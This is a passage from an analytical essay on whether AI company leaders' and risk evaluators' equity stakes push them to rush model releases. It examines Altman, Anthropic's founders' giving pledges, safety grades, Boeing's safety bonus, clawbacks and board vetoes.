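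OpenAI has since extended the system. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it wrote that it now monitors every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This takes computing power and staff time, and it applies to work that customers never see, so it is better evidence of caution than a public statement. Both the monitoring and OpenAI's decision to let METR's researchers in for three weeks are hard to reconcile with the simplest account of the October dismissals, which is that the company wanted to hide its weaknesses from METR.

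OpenAI's commercial needs explain some of this mixture. Altman testified that a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He said he did not believe he could raise $200 billion in donations for a nonprofit. Whether or not he was right, a leader who believes this has to keep the interest of investors, who want products.

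### What one leader's record can prove

Altman is a counterexample to the claim that having no shares is enough to free a leader from commercial pressure. Under him, OpenAI shortened its tests, launched a model just ahead of a rival's event and reportedly withheld computing power it had promised to safety researchers.

Supporters of a no-equity rule can fairly object that Altman always had some financial interests. But his known holdings gave him very little to gain from testing GPT-4o for one week instead of four, so something else must explain most of the hurry.

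Altman's record can't show what he would have done with shares. With 7% of OpenAI, he might have released GPT-4o even faster and listed the company in 2026. He might also have worried more about what an accident would cost him. Comparing him with leaders who own shares doesn't answer the question, because their companies have different products, investors and staff. Other people also shared in many of the decisions, and the public record seldom shows who asked for more time or who refused it.

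Altman declined shares rather than having them taken away, and he did so when OpenAI was young and he already had plenty of money. This makes him an unusual person to generalise from. A founder who lost a $30 billion stake under a new rule might become more careful, or might resent the rule and try to make the same money by investing in suppliers.

If OpenAI gave Altman shares, as he now wishes it had, researchers could run a better test by comparing how much time its risk evaluators received before and after the grant. They would have to allow for changes in competition and testing methods, but the leader and the company would be the same. The comparison would require OpenAI to start recording its evaluators' requests before the grant.

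## Does pledging shares away change the incentive? Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven founders fall between Sam Altman, who has no direct stake in his company, and Elon Musk, who owns nearly half of his. Each founder holds about $20 billion in stock and has promised to give away 80% of it. If a leader is hurrying to get rich, such a promise should remove most of that motive while leaving them enough stock to fear an accident.

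### What the founders own and what they promised

The seven founders' stakes are almost equal. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists their holdings at the end of September 2026, which ranged from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Together they held about 1.69 billion shares, or roughly 10% of the company. All seven planned to sell some shares in the November listing, so they may now own slightly less.

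Anthropic also pays its founders equally. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each received rights to about 2.9 million more shares in 2026, along with some options. They receive the shares in quarterly instalments over several years if they stay at the company. Unlike Musk's restricted shares at SpaceX, these awards don't depend on the company's market value, so the founders can't earn extra shares by taking risks to reach a target.

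In its October filing, Anthropic stated that the founders had "each pledged to dedicate 80% of their personal equity" to philanthropy (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The company called the pledges voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Holden Karnofsky disclosed the pledge of his wife, Daniela Amodei, in 2023, when the shares were worth far less, so she did not make it to impress investors before the listing. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, a little under 2% of his holding, into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money that will go to charity. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them.

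### What a lower share price would cost a founder

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it might still have to issue (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). A founder with 240 million shares therefore held stock worth about $19.9 billion. A founder who fulfills the pledge will give away $15.9 billion of that and keep $4.0 billion.

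If a safety delay lowers the share price by 5%, the founder loses about $1 billion, but would have kept only $0.2 billion of that. The table compares this loss with two real price changes.

| Change in share price | Effect on the whole stake | Money to give away | Money to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fall from $83 (example) | −$1.0 billion | −$0.8 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| 8.5% fall on 20 November | −$2.0 billion | −$1.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |
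| 15.9% rise on 30 November | +$3.5 billion | +$2.8 billion | +$0.7 billion |

If founders cared only about their own wealth, the pledge would cut each one's effective stake from about 1.4% of the company to 0.28%. But a founder who hopes to fund vaccines or safety research would also have less to give if the share price fell.

The release formula can include this motive. Let *g* be the value that a founder puts on a dollar to give away, compared with a dollar to keep. The founder releases a model early if

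(0.2 + 0.8*g*)*sV* + *B* > *cH*

Suppose an early release raises Anthropic's share price by 2%, which makes the founder's stake (*sV*) worth $0.4 billion more. Power and status (*B*) are worth $0.3 billion to the founder, and the weighted harm (*cH*) is $0.5 billion. Without a pledge, the founder gains $0.7 billion and releases the model. With the pledge, a founder who doesn't care about giving (*g* = 0) gains $0.38 billion and waits. A founder who values a dollar for charity as much as a dollar kept (*g* = 1) still gains $0.7 billion and releases it. The pledge changes the decision only if a dollar for charity is worth less than about 38 cents to the founder.

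For someone this rich, *g* could even be above 1. Another billion dollars would hardly change a founder's daily life, but it could pay for a lot of medical treatment. A pledge may therefore keep a founder motivated to make more money when they would otherwise have had enough.

However, a founder who gives in order to help people should also care about the people an unsafe model would hurt. In the example, the early release adds about $0.32 billion to the founder's donations and causes $50 billion of expected harm, so each extra dollar would have to do more than $150 of good to offset the harm. Even if the founder counts the other six founders' pledges and the shares Anthropic has put into its own charitable fund, the release adds only about $3.6 billion to charity, and each dollar would have to do about $14 of good. A consistent altruist would take a large risk for this money only if they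 thought it could do a very large amount of good per dollar.

The pledge is less reassuring if a founder underestimates the harm, or cares more about particular charitable projects than about strangers in general. It may also make a bias harder to notice, because someone who would be ashamed to rush a release to get richer might not be ashamed to rush it to fund a malaria programme.

### Other charitable reasons to want a high price

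Anthropic's charitable fund, the Public Benefit Fund, holds 846.8 million shares. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the $83 listing price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth roughly $42 billion. Anyone who cares about the fund's work therefore has a reason to want the share price to reach that threshold. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar arrangement, under which it will receive extra shares if OpenAI's value rises far enough.

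Employees have a similar interest. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme, and the company adds three shares for each one that its longer-serving employees pledge. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million of stock can therefore direct $4 million to charity, and a 5% fall in the share price would reduce that donation by $200,000. Staff who want little money for themselves may still watch the price closely because it affects how much they can give.

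### Votes that outlast the shares

Founders who give away their shares keep almost all their power. Their joint control share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. According to Sataua, founders keep this vote as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares they had at the listing. For a typical founder, that is about 4.8 million shares, worth $0.4 billion at $83 a share. A founder who had given away the other 98% would lose only $20 million if the price fell 5%, but would still have the same vote on how to use the control share.

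The pledge therefore doesn't reduce the private benefits of control. The main check on any one founder is the other six, because the control share follows the votes of public shareholders unless most of the founders agree on how to vote, as Lichtenberg reports.

An Anthropic founder who sells or gives away every share loses the vote, while the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who oversee the founders, may not directly hold any shares. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

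The trust was slow to use its main power, appointing directors. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026. By the time of the listing, people with no direct stake had appointed most of the directors. Anthropic may have been cautious that autumn because of the directors' influence as well as the founders' pledges, and the company hasn't published how the board made its decisions.

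### What Anthropic did after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several measures that slowed the company. The best known was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned settings that a thief would need in order to copy it. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was too slow.

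Other measures affected sales and research more directly. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, which delayed some launches. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

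*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The staff moves and the paused releases are better evidence of caution than the training delay, because Anthropic loses engineering work on its models or sales, which could help a rival overtake it.

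Outsiders can't tell how much the training delay cost. Anthropic still has to pay for the computers it reserved, but it can use them for other work. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

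Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A typical founder became $3.5 billion richer on paper. In the earlier examples, an early release usually raised the company's value, but if investors liked this delay, owning shares rewarded the founders for waiting.

But a single day's trading is weak evidence that they did. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which may have convinced some investors that its technology was far ahead. The same essay called for strict regulation, and investors may have expected this to hurt Anthropic's rivals more. A reputation for caution may also have commercial value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic included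 Amodei's reputation among the risks it described to investors.

The announcement also came after Anthropic had raised $81 billion from the listing. Announcing a delay a week before the sale would have been a harder test, because a bad reaction could have reduced the amount raised. The founders can't sell most of their remaining shares for up to a year after the listing, although some may become available after about six months. They will face another test in 2027 if risk evaluators ask for more time just before the founders can sell.

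### How much time the delay gained

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect. According to the model of Lifland's AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

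The estimate is so low because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods, and the model that starts training in January can use whatever they find. Anthropic was also speeding up. In November METR, the outside evaluator, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Ortutay reports. At that speed, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, it would make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace.

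Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have more effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that such forecasts are very uncertain.

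These figures measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk by more than two or three extra days would suggest. But the estimate shows that a delay can look like a big setback in a race between companies and still have little effect on the pace of the technology.

### Why Anthropic won't stop alone

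Before the listing, Anthropic gave investors little reason to expect a costly slowdown. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did, but would pace its development only if the whole industry did the same. He also thought the company played down its willingness to pay for safety. Its business plan relied on using AI to build better AI, and it warned that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. A month later, it delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else, which was more cautious than his reading implied.

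Anthropic has still not promised to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that Anthropic can build it safely. He wrote that the company would stop if it no longer believed that.

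Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to set an example that other companies have to follow. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He would therefore have a reason to want commercial success even if he gave away every share.

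Critics think this strategy makes the danger worse. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have since signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but not always. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

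RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic with the familiar argument that a careful company should build advanced AI before a careless one does. If Anthropic's leaders see an 80% chance that things will go well with Anthropic ahead, but only a 60% chance with a rival ahead, they would believe that the risk of disaster would double from 20% to 40% if Anthropic stopped while others continued. Giving up their shares would not weaken that reason to continue.

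The founders' pledges probably explain little of this record. A founder who wanted only wealth might have made the same announcement if he expected investors to welcome it, and one with no shares might still have refused to go further. The paused releases are consistent with the founders being willing to lose some revenue for safety, but they don't show that the pledges changed the founders' decisions.

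### Leaders' stakes and companies' safety grades

Comparing Anthropic with its rivals may not solve this problem. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the results for five of these companies alongside their leaders' holdings.

| Company | Grade (score out of 4.3) | Leaders' direct stakes |
|---|---|---|
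| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | About 1.4% for each of seven founders, with 80% pledged |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | None for Altman; about 3.5% for Brockman |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | No confirmed figure for Hassabis |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | A large founder's stake for Zuckerberg |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 48.4% of its owner, SpaceX, for Musk, counting options and restricted shares |

The companies whose leaders own the most have the worst safety grades, but this could easily be a coincidence. This comparison leaves out Google DeepMind, because Hassabis's stake is unknown, and uses Altman's stake for OpenAI. The order from smallest stake to largest is OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The order from best grade to worst is the same, except that Anthropic comes before OpenAI. Of the 24 possible orders of four companies, four are at least this close to the order of the stakes, so a match this good would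 happen one time in six if stakes had no connection with safety.

If Brockman's stake represents OpenAI instead, the two orders match exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the choice of leader, and a researcher who chooses after seeing the grades can make the connection look stronger or weaker.

Part of the connection could also come from how the experts graded the companies. One of the indicators is the company's structure, so Anthropic can earn credit for having a trust even if the trust never changes a decision. But averaging the other five groups of indicators ranks the companies in the same order. Companies also look better when they publish more. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the institute's questionnaire, but xAI did not, so the experts had less evidence of anything it was doing well.

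The companies differ in many other ways that could affect safety. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which may demand reliability, while Meta earns its money from advertising. Google DeepMind can rely on a rich parent company. The values of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to start the company, are an even more likely explanation. People who worry about AI may be more likely both to promise their shares to charity and to pay for safety tests, in which case the pledge would not be what causes the caution.

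Changes in the grades over time give another reason for doubt, because something other than the leaders' shares must have caused them. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, although Altman had no direct stake at either date. Meta rose from D to D+ while Zuckerberg remained in control.

Researchers would need about 30 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly strong link between stakes and safety (a correlation of 0.5), but the institute found only nine to grade. Even with 30, the founders' values could explain both the stakes and the safety.

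The founders' donations may eventually provide a better comparison. All seven started with nearly equal stakes and work at the same company. If some give their shares away years before others, researchers could check whether those who had already given were more willing to delay the same release. Early givers might have been more cautious from the start, so Anthropic would need to record the founders' judgements before any of them made large gifts.

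## Can pay be designed to favour safety?

Anthropic's founders chose to pledge their shares and can change their minds. A company could instead set binding rules for pay, starting with the people who judge whether a model is safe. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Adam Scholl pointed out that nearly all of these risk evaluators at AI companies received much of their pay in shares. If they warned that a model was too dangerous to release and the company listened, their shares would probably lose value. Scholl proposed paying them in cash rather than shares.

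### Cash for risk evaluators

Suppose two evaluators each earn $900,000 a year. One has built up $2 million of company shares, while the other has always been paid in cash. If they recommend a delay that lowers the share price by 5%, the first loses $100,000 and the second loses nothing. Paying evaluators in cash removes this penalty, but they still need to please their manager and keep their jobs. It also doesn't change the leader's incentives, so it helps only if the leader acts on the evaluators' advice.

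Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would be cheap. A participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal estimated that mid-level technical staff at the large laboratories earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. At that rate, replacing the shares of 100 evaluators with cash would cost about $57 million a year. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day between July and September 2026. Pay has probably risen since 2024, but even ten times that cost would be about three days of revenue.

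Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Testers clearly do, but the researchers who design the tests and the executives who act on the results might too. If the rule covered everyone with a say in the decision, it would include the chief executive and so ban leaders from holding equity. Even under a narrow rule, an engineer who wanted to move into testing would have to give up future shares and sell existing ones.

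Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that AI companies should pay evaluators in cash, but he also set out the best objection he knew of. An evaluator who owns shares and still calls for a halt is visibly giving up money, which makes the warning more convincing. Colleagues may also respect a costly decision more if it comes from someone paid as they are than from separate safety staff. One reply was that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that an evaluator's sacrifice or loyalty makes no difference. Greenblatt agreed with the principle but didn't expect companies to work that way.

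Greenblatt's conclusion looks right, because owning shares makes an evaluator's warnings easier to believe but their approvals harder to believe. When an evaluator with $2 million in shares approves a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model is safe or the evaluator is protecting the money. Evaluators probably approve far more models than they try to stop, so the credibility of their approvals matters more often.

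### Joe Carlsmith's shares

Scholl raised the issue again in November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character. Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking shares, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do a lot to remove it. But he planned to accept them for now and reconsider later. He said he could donate some of the money, and that he also valued the security and freedom it would give him and that he could use it to help his family.

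Carlsmith distinguished several possible rules. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while matching their colleagues' total pay. It could also pay safety staff less, or people could expect them to turn down shares voluntarily. He worried that lower pay would drive strong researchers, especially those who cared somewhat about safety but also about money, to build more capable models instead.

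His decision suggests that relying on leaders to sacrifice their equity won't remove much of it. He took the risk of bias seriously and had discussed it publicly, but still found the money hard to refuse. He would give up much less under a rule that replaced shares with cash of equal value.

An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought shares were a minor source of bias. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity, and couldn't recall ever thinking about the share price when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They thought friends and colleagues had far more influence, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered at least ten times as much as shares. Another participant replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. If the employee is right, cash pay would still remove one bias, but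 evaluators would be less independent than their pay suggested.

### Shares that depend on safety targets

Leaders could keep their equity but receive more of it if the company is safe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests using performance share units, which are promises to deliver shares, usually after three years, with the number depending on performance. A leader might receive 1.5 million shares if the company met its safety goals and 500,000 if it had a serious accident. This would give leaders a financial reason to be cautious, as long as the goals measured safety well.

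According to the chapter, tying leaders' pay to safety goals would probably not work. A leader rewarded for a low number of reported incidents can meet the goal by looking for fewer of them, and one rewarded for high scores on safety tests has a reason to prefer easy tests. Whoever does the measuring also gains power over everyone's pay, and a board that has come to favour profit could adjust the results. The chapter therefore presents an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the better option.

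Timing is just as difficult. A company can discover biased answers or a copyright violation within a three-year vesting period, but a researcher's work might contribute to a disaster long after the shares have vested. The authors think few people would accept a job whose shares took far longer to vest. A participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal suggested shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and greatly improves the world, which would reward the right outcome, but nobody could say when the shares should pay out.

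There is little sign that AI leaders are paid this way. Neither Musk's newest SpaceX shares nor the latest awards to Anthropic's founders depend on safety. Only 58 of about 2,500 American companies that reported on executive pay in 2026 took AI into account, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI in Incentive Plans* (2026). *AI* (2026), a post on a blog for pay advisers, reports that only 12% of those 58, or about seven companies, used an explicit AI measure. The post discusses these measures as a way to speed up companies' adoption of AI, which is a different goal from making AI safe.

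### Boeing's safety bonus

Boeing, whose mistakes can kill hundreds of people, has included safety and quality measures in its annual bonus since 2021. The 2025 bonus used one score for executives and more than 100,000 other employees. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) gives the breakdown.

| Measure | Points for meeting the target | Points awarded for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40 | 76 |
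| Core earnings per share | 20 | 0 |
| Revenue | 20 | 40 |
| Safety and execution | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 131 |

The safety measures included injuries, the hours spent redoing faulty work and the number of jobs still unfinished when an aircraft left the factory. Boeing developed several of them with its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. But "execution" means progress on business plans, and Boeing's summary of the results includes delays in certifying new aircraft. The same 20 points can therefore reward executives for preventing injuries and penalise them for delays.

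The sums at stake were small for the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg. His target pay for 2025 was $22 million, including a $3 million annual bonus, according to Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The 15 points for safety and execution brought him $450,000, about 2% of his target pay. He also received about $7.9 million of restricted shares that year, so a 10% rise in the share price would have been worth more to him than those 15 points.

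The board's pay committee also had a lot of discretion. It gave the individual safety goals no fixed weights and reached the score through a "holistic review". It could have cut any top executive's bonus to zero for poor personal performance, but gave them all the standard score.

Boeing's bonus had included safety measures for about three years when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. One accident can't show that the bonus had no effect, since there might have been more without it. But a missed financial target brought a much larger penalty. Performance shares that Boeing granted in 2023 paid nothing because the company missed its cash-flow goal by about $27 billion. Boeing blamed this mainly on the production slowdown after the accident, a strike and problems with fixed-price contracts. This supports the argument that executives with shares lose money when accidents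 happen, at least when an accident stops the company from selling its product.

Boeing went further in March 2024, two months after the accident, by granting performance shares with a safety condition that could only reduce the payout, according to *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*, a note in its accounts. In 2025 it replaced performance shares with options, the form of pay most closely linked to risk-taking in other industries. When it brought back performance shares in 2026, the stated targets were cash flow and shareholder returns. Even a company with a recent public failure may not keep a strict safety condition for long.

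### Holding periods and clawback

A long holding period stops a leader from selling shares before a flaw comes to light. In 2026 Boeing granted a fifth of its executives' long-term pay in shares that vest after three years, and executives must then keep them for two more. Boeing also bans its executives from buying contracts that protect them if the share price falls. These rules address the motive to profit quickly, but a leader still has a reason to hurry if doing so would bring a lasting rise in the share price. A holding period also ties up a leader's money for years, so the leader may demand more pay.

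Clawback means taking back pay that has already been awarded. American listed companies must recover executives' bonuses after certain accounting errors, and Boeing also uses clawback for safety. Its board may reclaim incentive pay from an executive who broke a rule, or negligently supervised someone who did, if the violation made a product unsafe and could seriously harm the company, its customers or the public.

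A clawback has to be much larger than the gain it is meant to discourage. In the running example, the leader makes $0.6 billion by releasing a model early and selling the shares, and there is a one-in-twenty chance of an accident. If the company reclaimed only the $0.6 billion after an accident, the expected penalty would be $30 million. To cancel the gain, it would have to reclaim about $12 billion. If the board could prove the leader's responsibility only half the time, the figure would be $24 billion, most of the leader's $30 billion stake.

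Few boards would demand that much, and a leader who had followed every rule could argue they owed nothing. Both reforms also usually apply to pay the company awards, but founders such as Zuckerberg own most of their shares outright and would have to agree to put those shares under the new rules.

A rival can also reimburse a leader for pay lost as a penalty. When Boeing hired Jesus Malave from Lockheed Martin as its chief financial officer in 2025, it paid him $7 million to offset shares that Lockheed had clawed back. Boeing does not connect that clawback with safety, but AI companies could do the same for a leader who had lost pay after an accident.

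### Paying leaders in company debt

A company could also promise its leader a fixed sum, such as $100 million in ten years, and treat the promise as an ordinary debt. The leader would gain nothing extra if the share price soared and could lose most of the money if the company went bankrupt.

Debt works best as a replacement for shares. For a leader who also stands to make $0.6 billion on shares, a one-in-twenty chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of only $5 million. Even a leader paid entirely in debt would have no financial reason to prevent harm the company could afford. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so an accident that cost it $20 billion would leave it able to pay its leaders in full. A leader paid this way might also reject useful products, because the gains would go to other people.

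### Bonds tied to a company's mission

The Harvard chapter describes two kinds of debt that a company could sell to lenders who care about its mission. A corporate social responsibility bond doesn't have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper", or FLY paper, is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission.

Suppose a start-up's shares are worth $10 billion, its founder owns 20% of them, and it borrows $500 million through one of these designs. Under the first, the company must repay the $500 million if it misses the safety goals, and the founder in effect bears $100 million of that. Under the second, suppose the loan turns into 10% of the company. The founder's stake falls from 20% to 18%, while the shares rise to $10.5 billion in total because the company no longer owes the $500 million. The founder is about $110 million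 poorer.

Both designs penalise every shareholder, including staff and investors, whom a rule about the leader's pay would miss. The start-up can also use the borrowed cash to pay staff, and so give out fewer shares. But in this example, the founder would still profit from abandoning the mission if doing so raised the company's value by more than about $500 million under the first design, or about $600 million under the second.

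Another weakness of FLY paper is that lenders who cared mainly about money would hope for the mission to fail, because in the example failure would let them swap a $500 million loan for shares worth about $1.05 billion. It would also still need a referee to judge whether the founders had abandoned the mission.

According to the chapter, the main obstacle is a shortage of willing lenders, since private companies can't easily raise money from the general public. Being listed removes part of that obstacle because the company can offer securities to ordinary investors. But the largest AI companies would need to sell many of these bonds. Anthropic alone owes $70.7 billion for computing and other commitments in a single year.

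### Selling outside holdings

A leader who owns part of a supplier can profit from the AI company's growth without owning any of its shares. The simplest remedy is to sell the outside holding (divestment). Another is a blind trust, in which an independent manager takes over the investments and can trade them without telling the owner.

Blind trusts suit shares that the manager can sell quickly. Altman owns about a third of Helion, a private company with no revenue. If he put that stake in a trust, he would know what the trust held until the manager sold the stake, which could take years. A forced sale might also bring a low price and unsettle Helion's other investors. Divestment would remove his profit from OpenAI's energy deals, but not the influence and interest that he says keep him in the job.

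Disclosure is a less demanding measure, but it also has less effect. At Boeing, every director and executive fills in a questionnaire about possible conflicts of interest each year. A board committee considers deals worth more than $120,000 in which they or their close relatives have a stake. Directors must also stay out of any discussion that affects their own interests. Altman's recusal from the Helion deal was narrower and covered only the final decisions. Disclosure lets other people judge how far to trust a leader's advice, but the leader can still profit from that advice.

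### How the reforms compare

| Reform | Motive it reaches | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the leader's equity | Profit from the company's growth | Power, outside holdings, pressure from staff and investors | The leader no longer shares in losses; buying out a founder could cost billions |
| Cash for risk evaluators | Evaluators' fear of losing money | The leader's own motives | About $57 million a year for 100 people at 2024 pay |
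| Safety-linked shares | Profit, if the targets are sound | Harm that is late or hard to measure | A trusted referee |
| Long holding periods | Profit from a quick sale | Profit from a lasting price rise | Leaders may demand higher pay |
| Clawback | Profit kept after an accident | Harm that nobody can trace to the leader | Legal disputes; rivals may refund the penalty |
| Pay in company debt | Gambles that could bankrupt the company | Harm that the company can afford | Less reason to develop useful products |
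| Mission-linked bonds | All shareholders' profit from abandoning the mission | Gains larger than the penalty | Few willing lenders |
| Selling outside holdings | Profit from suppliers and partners | The leader's equity and power | Slow sales at low prices |
| Disclosure | None directly | Every motive | Paperwork and lost privacy |

Removing equity is easier to check than most of the alternatives, because nobody has to measure safety or decide who caused an accident. Removing it would be much easier with a newly hired leader than with a founder. OpenAI can't simply confiscate the shares Brockman already owns, and buying them would cost almost $30 billion.

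A company can't both remove its leader's shares and make the leader hold them for ten years, so it has to decide whether an accident would cost shareholders enough to make ownership a reason for caution. Cash pay for evaluators and the sale of outside holdings make sense either way. Paying evaluators in cash is the best place to start, because it costs little and doesn't require the founders' money or the lenders' permission.

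### Cash, competitors and recruitment

Young companies may be unable to replace equity with cash. Even at OpenAI, stock pay was on course to equal about 46% of revenue in 2025, according to Newser. The figure was 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook in the year before each went public. But a company could afford to pay its leaders and evaluators in cash long before it could afford to pay its whole staff that way.

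Rivals could also hire away anyone who disliked the new terms. Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth up to $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic offers base salaries above $400,000 to compete for staff, but worries about how great wealth will affect their commitment to its mission. The Harvard chapter adds that people who doubt the warnings about AI, and investors too, may prefer a company with fewer rules and higher pay.

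The people who stayed might care more about safety, which would help the careful company. But if it lost too many good engineers, a less careful competitor could take the lead. Weiss's test for an unusual company structure is whether it improves decisions without driving away the money and talent needed to build AI responsibly. A rule covering every leading company would largely solve the problem within one country, but not between countries.

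### Checks that don't depend on pay

No pay rule addresses a leader's wish for power. If Anthropic's founders were paid nothing, for example, their joint share of control would stay the same. Only a check that can overrule or remove a leader limits that power directly.

Directors with no financial interest and a veto over releases are one such check. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has this role, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of their agreements with the company, according to Fortune (2025). Financial independence isn't enough, because a director can also want influence or admiration. A veto also offers little protection if the directors lack the time and expertise to use it, or if the staff can force them out, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

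Outside evaluators such as METR have less to gain from one company's success, and they can warn the public even if they can't block a release. However, they usually depend on the company for access. If Anthropic lets them work inside the company, as Mowshowitz expects, it will be harder to keep bad results from them, but its leader will not have to act on their advice.

An insurer could have more leverage if the law required AI companies to carry cover for catastrophes. It would not earn a place in history if a company launched first, and it could raise its price or refuse cover. Trout argues that insurers are better suited than young companies to consider rare disasters. European insurers, for example, must hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. But he accepts that insurers also face short-term pressure, since the person who sells a policy may have left before a claim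 arrives.

An unused veto is hard to interpret, because leaders may be proposing only safe releases or the directors may be approving everything. To tell the difference, a company could record the leader's planned release date before the directors see the test results, then compare it with the final decision. A regulator could also test the directors, as airports test security staff with fake weapons. It would give them realistic results for an invented model with a serious hidden danger and see whether they stopped its release.

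Cases in which directors actually used their veto would be better evidence, particularly if the directors kept their seats afterwards. The most informative cases would come just after a rival's launch, when a leader's wish to win is probably strongest. If the directors could make a determined leader wait even then, the veto would be restraining a motive that no change in pay can affect.
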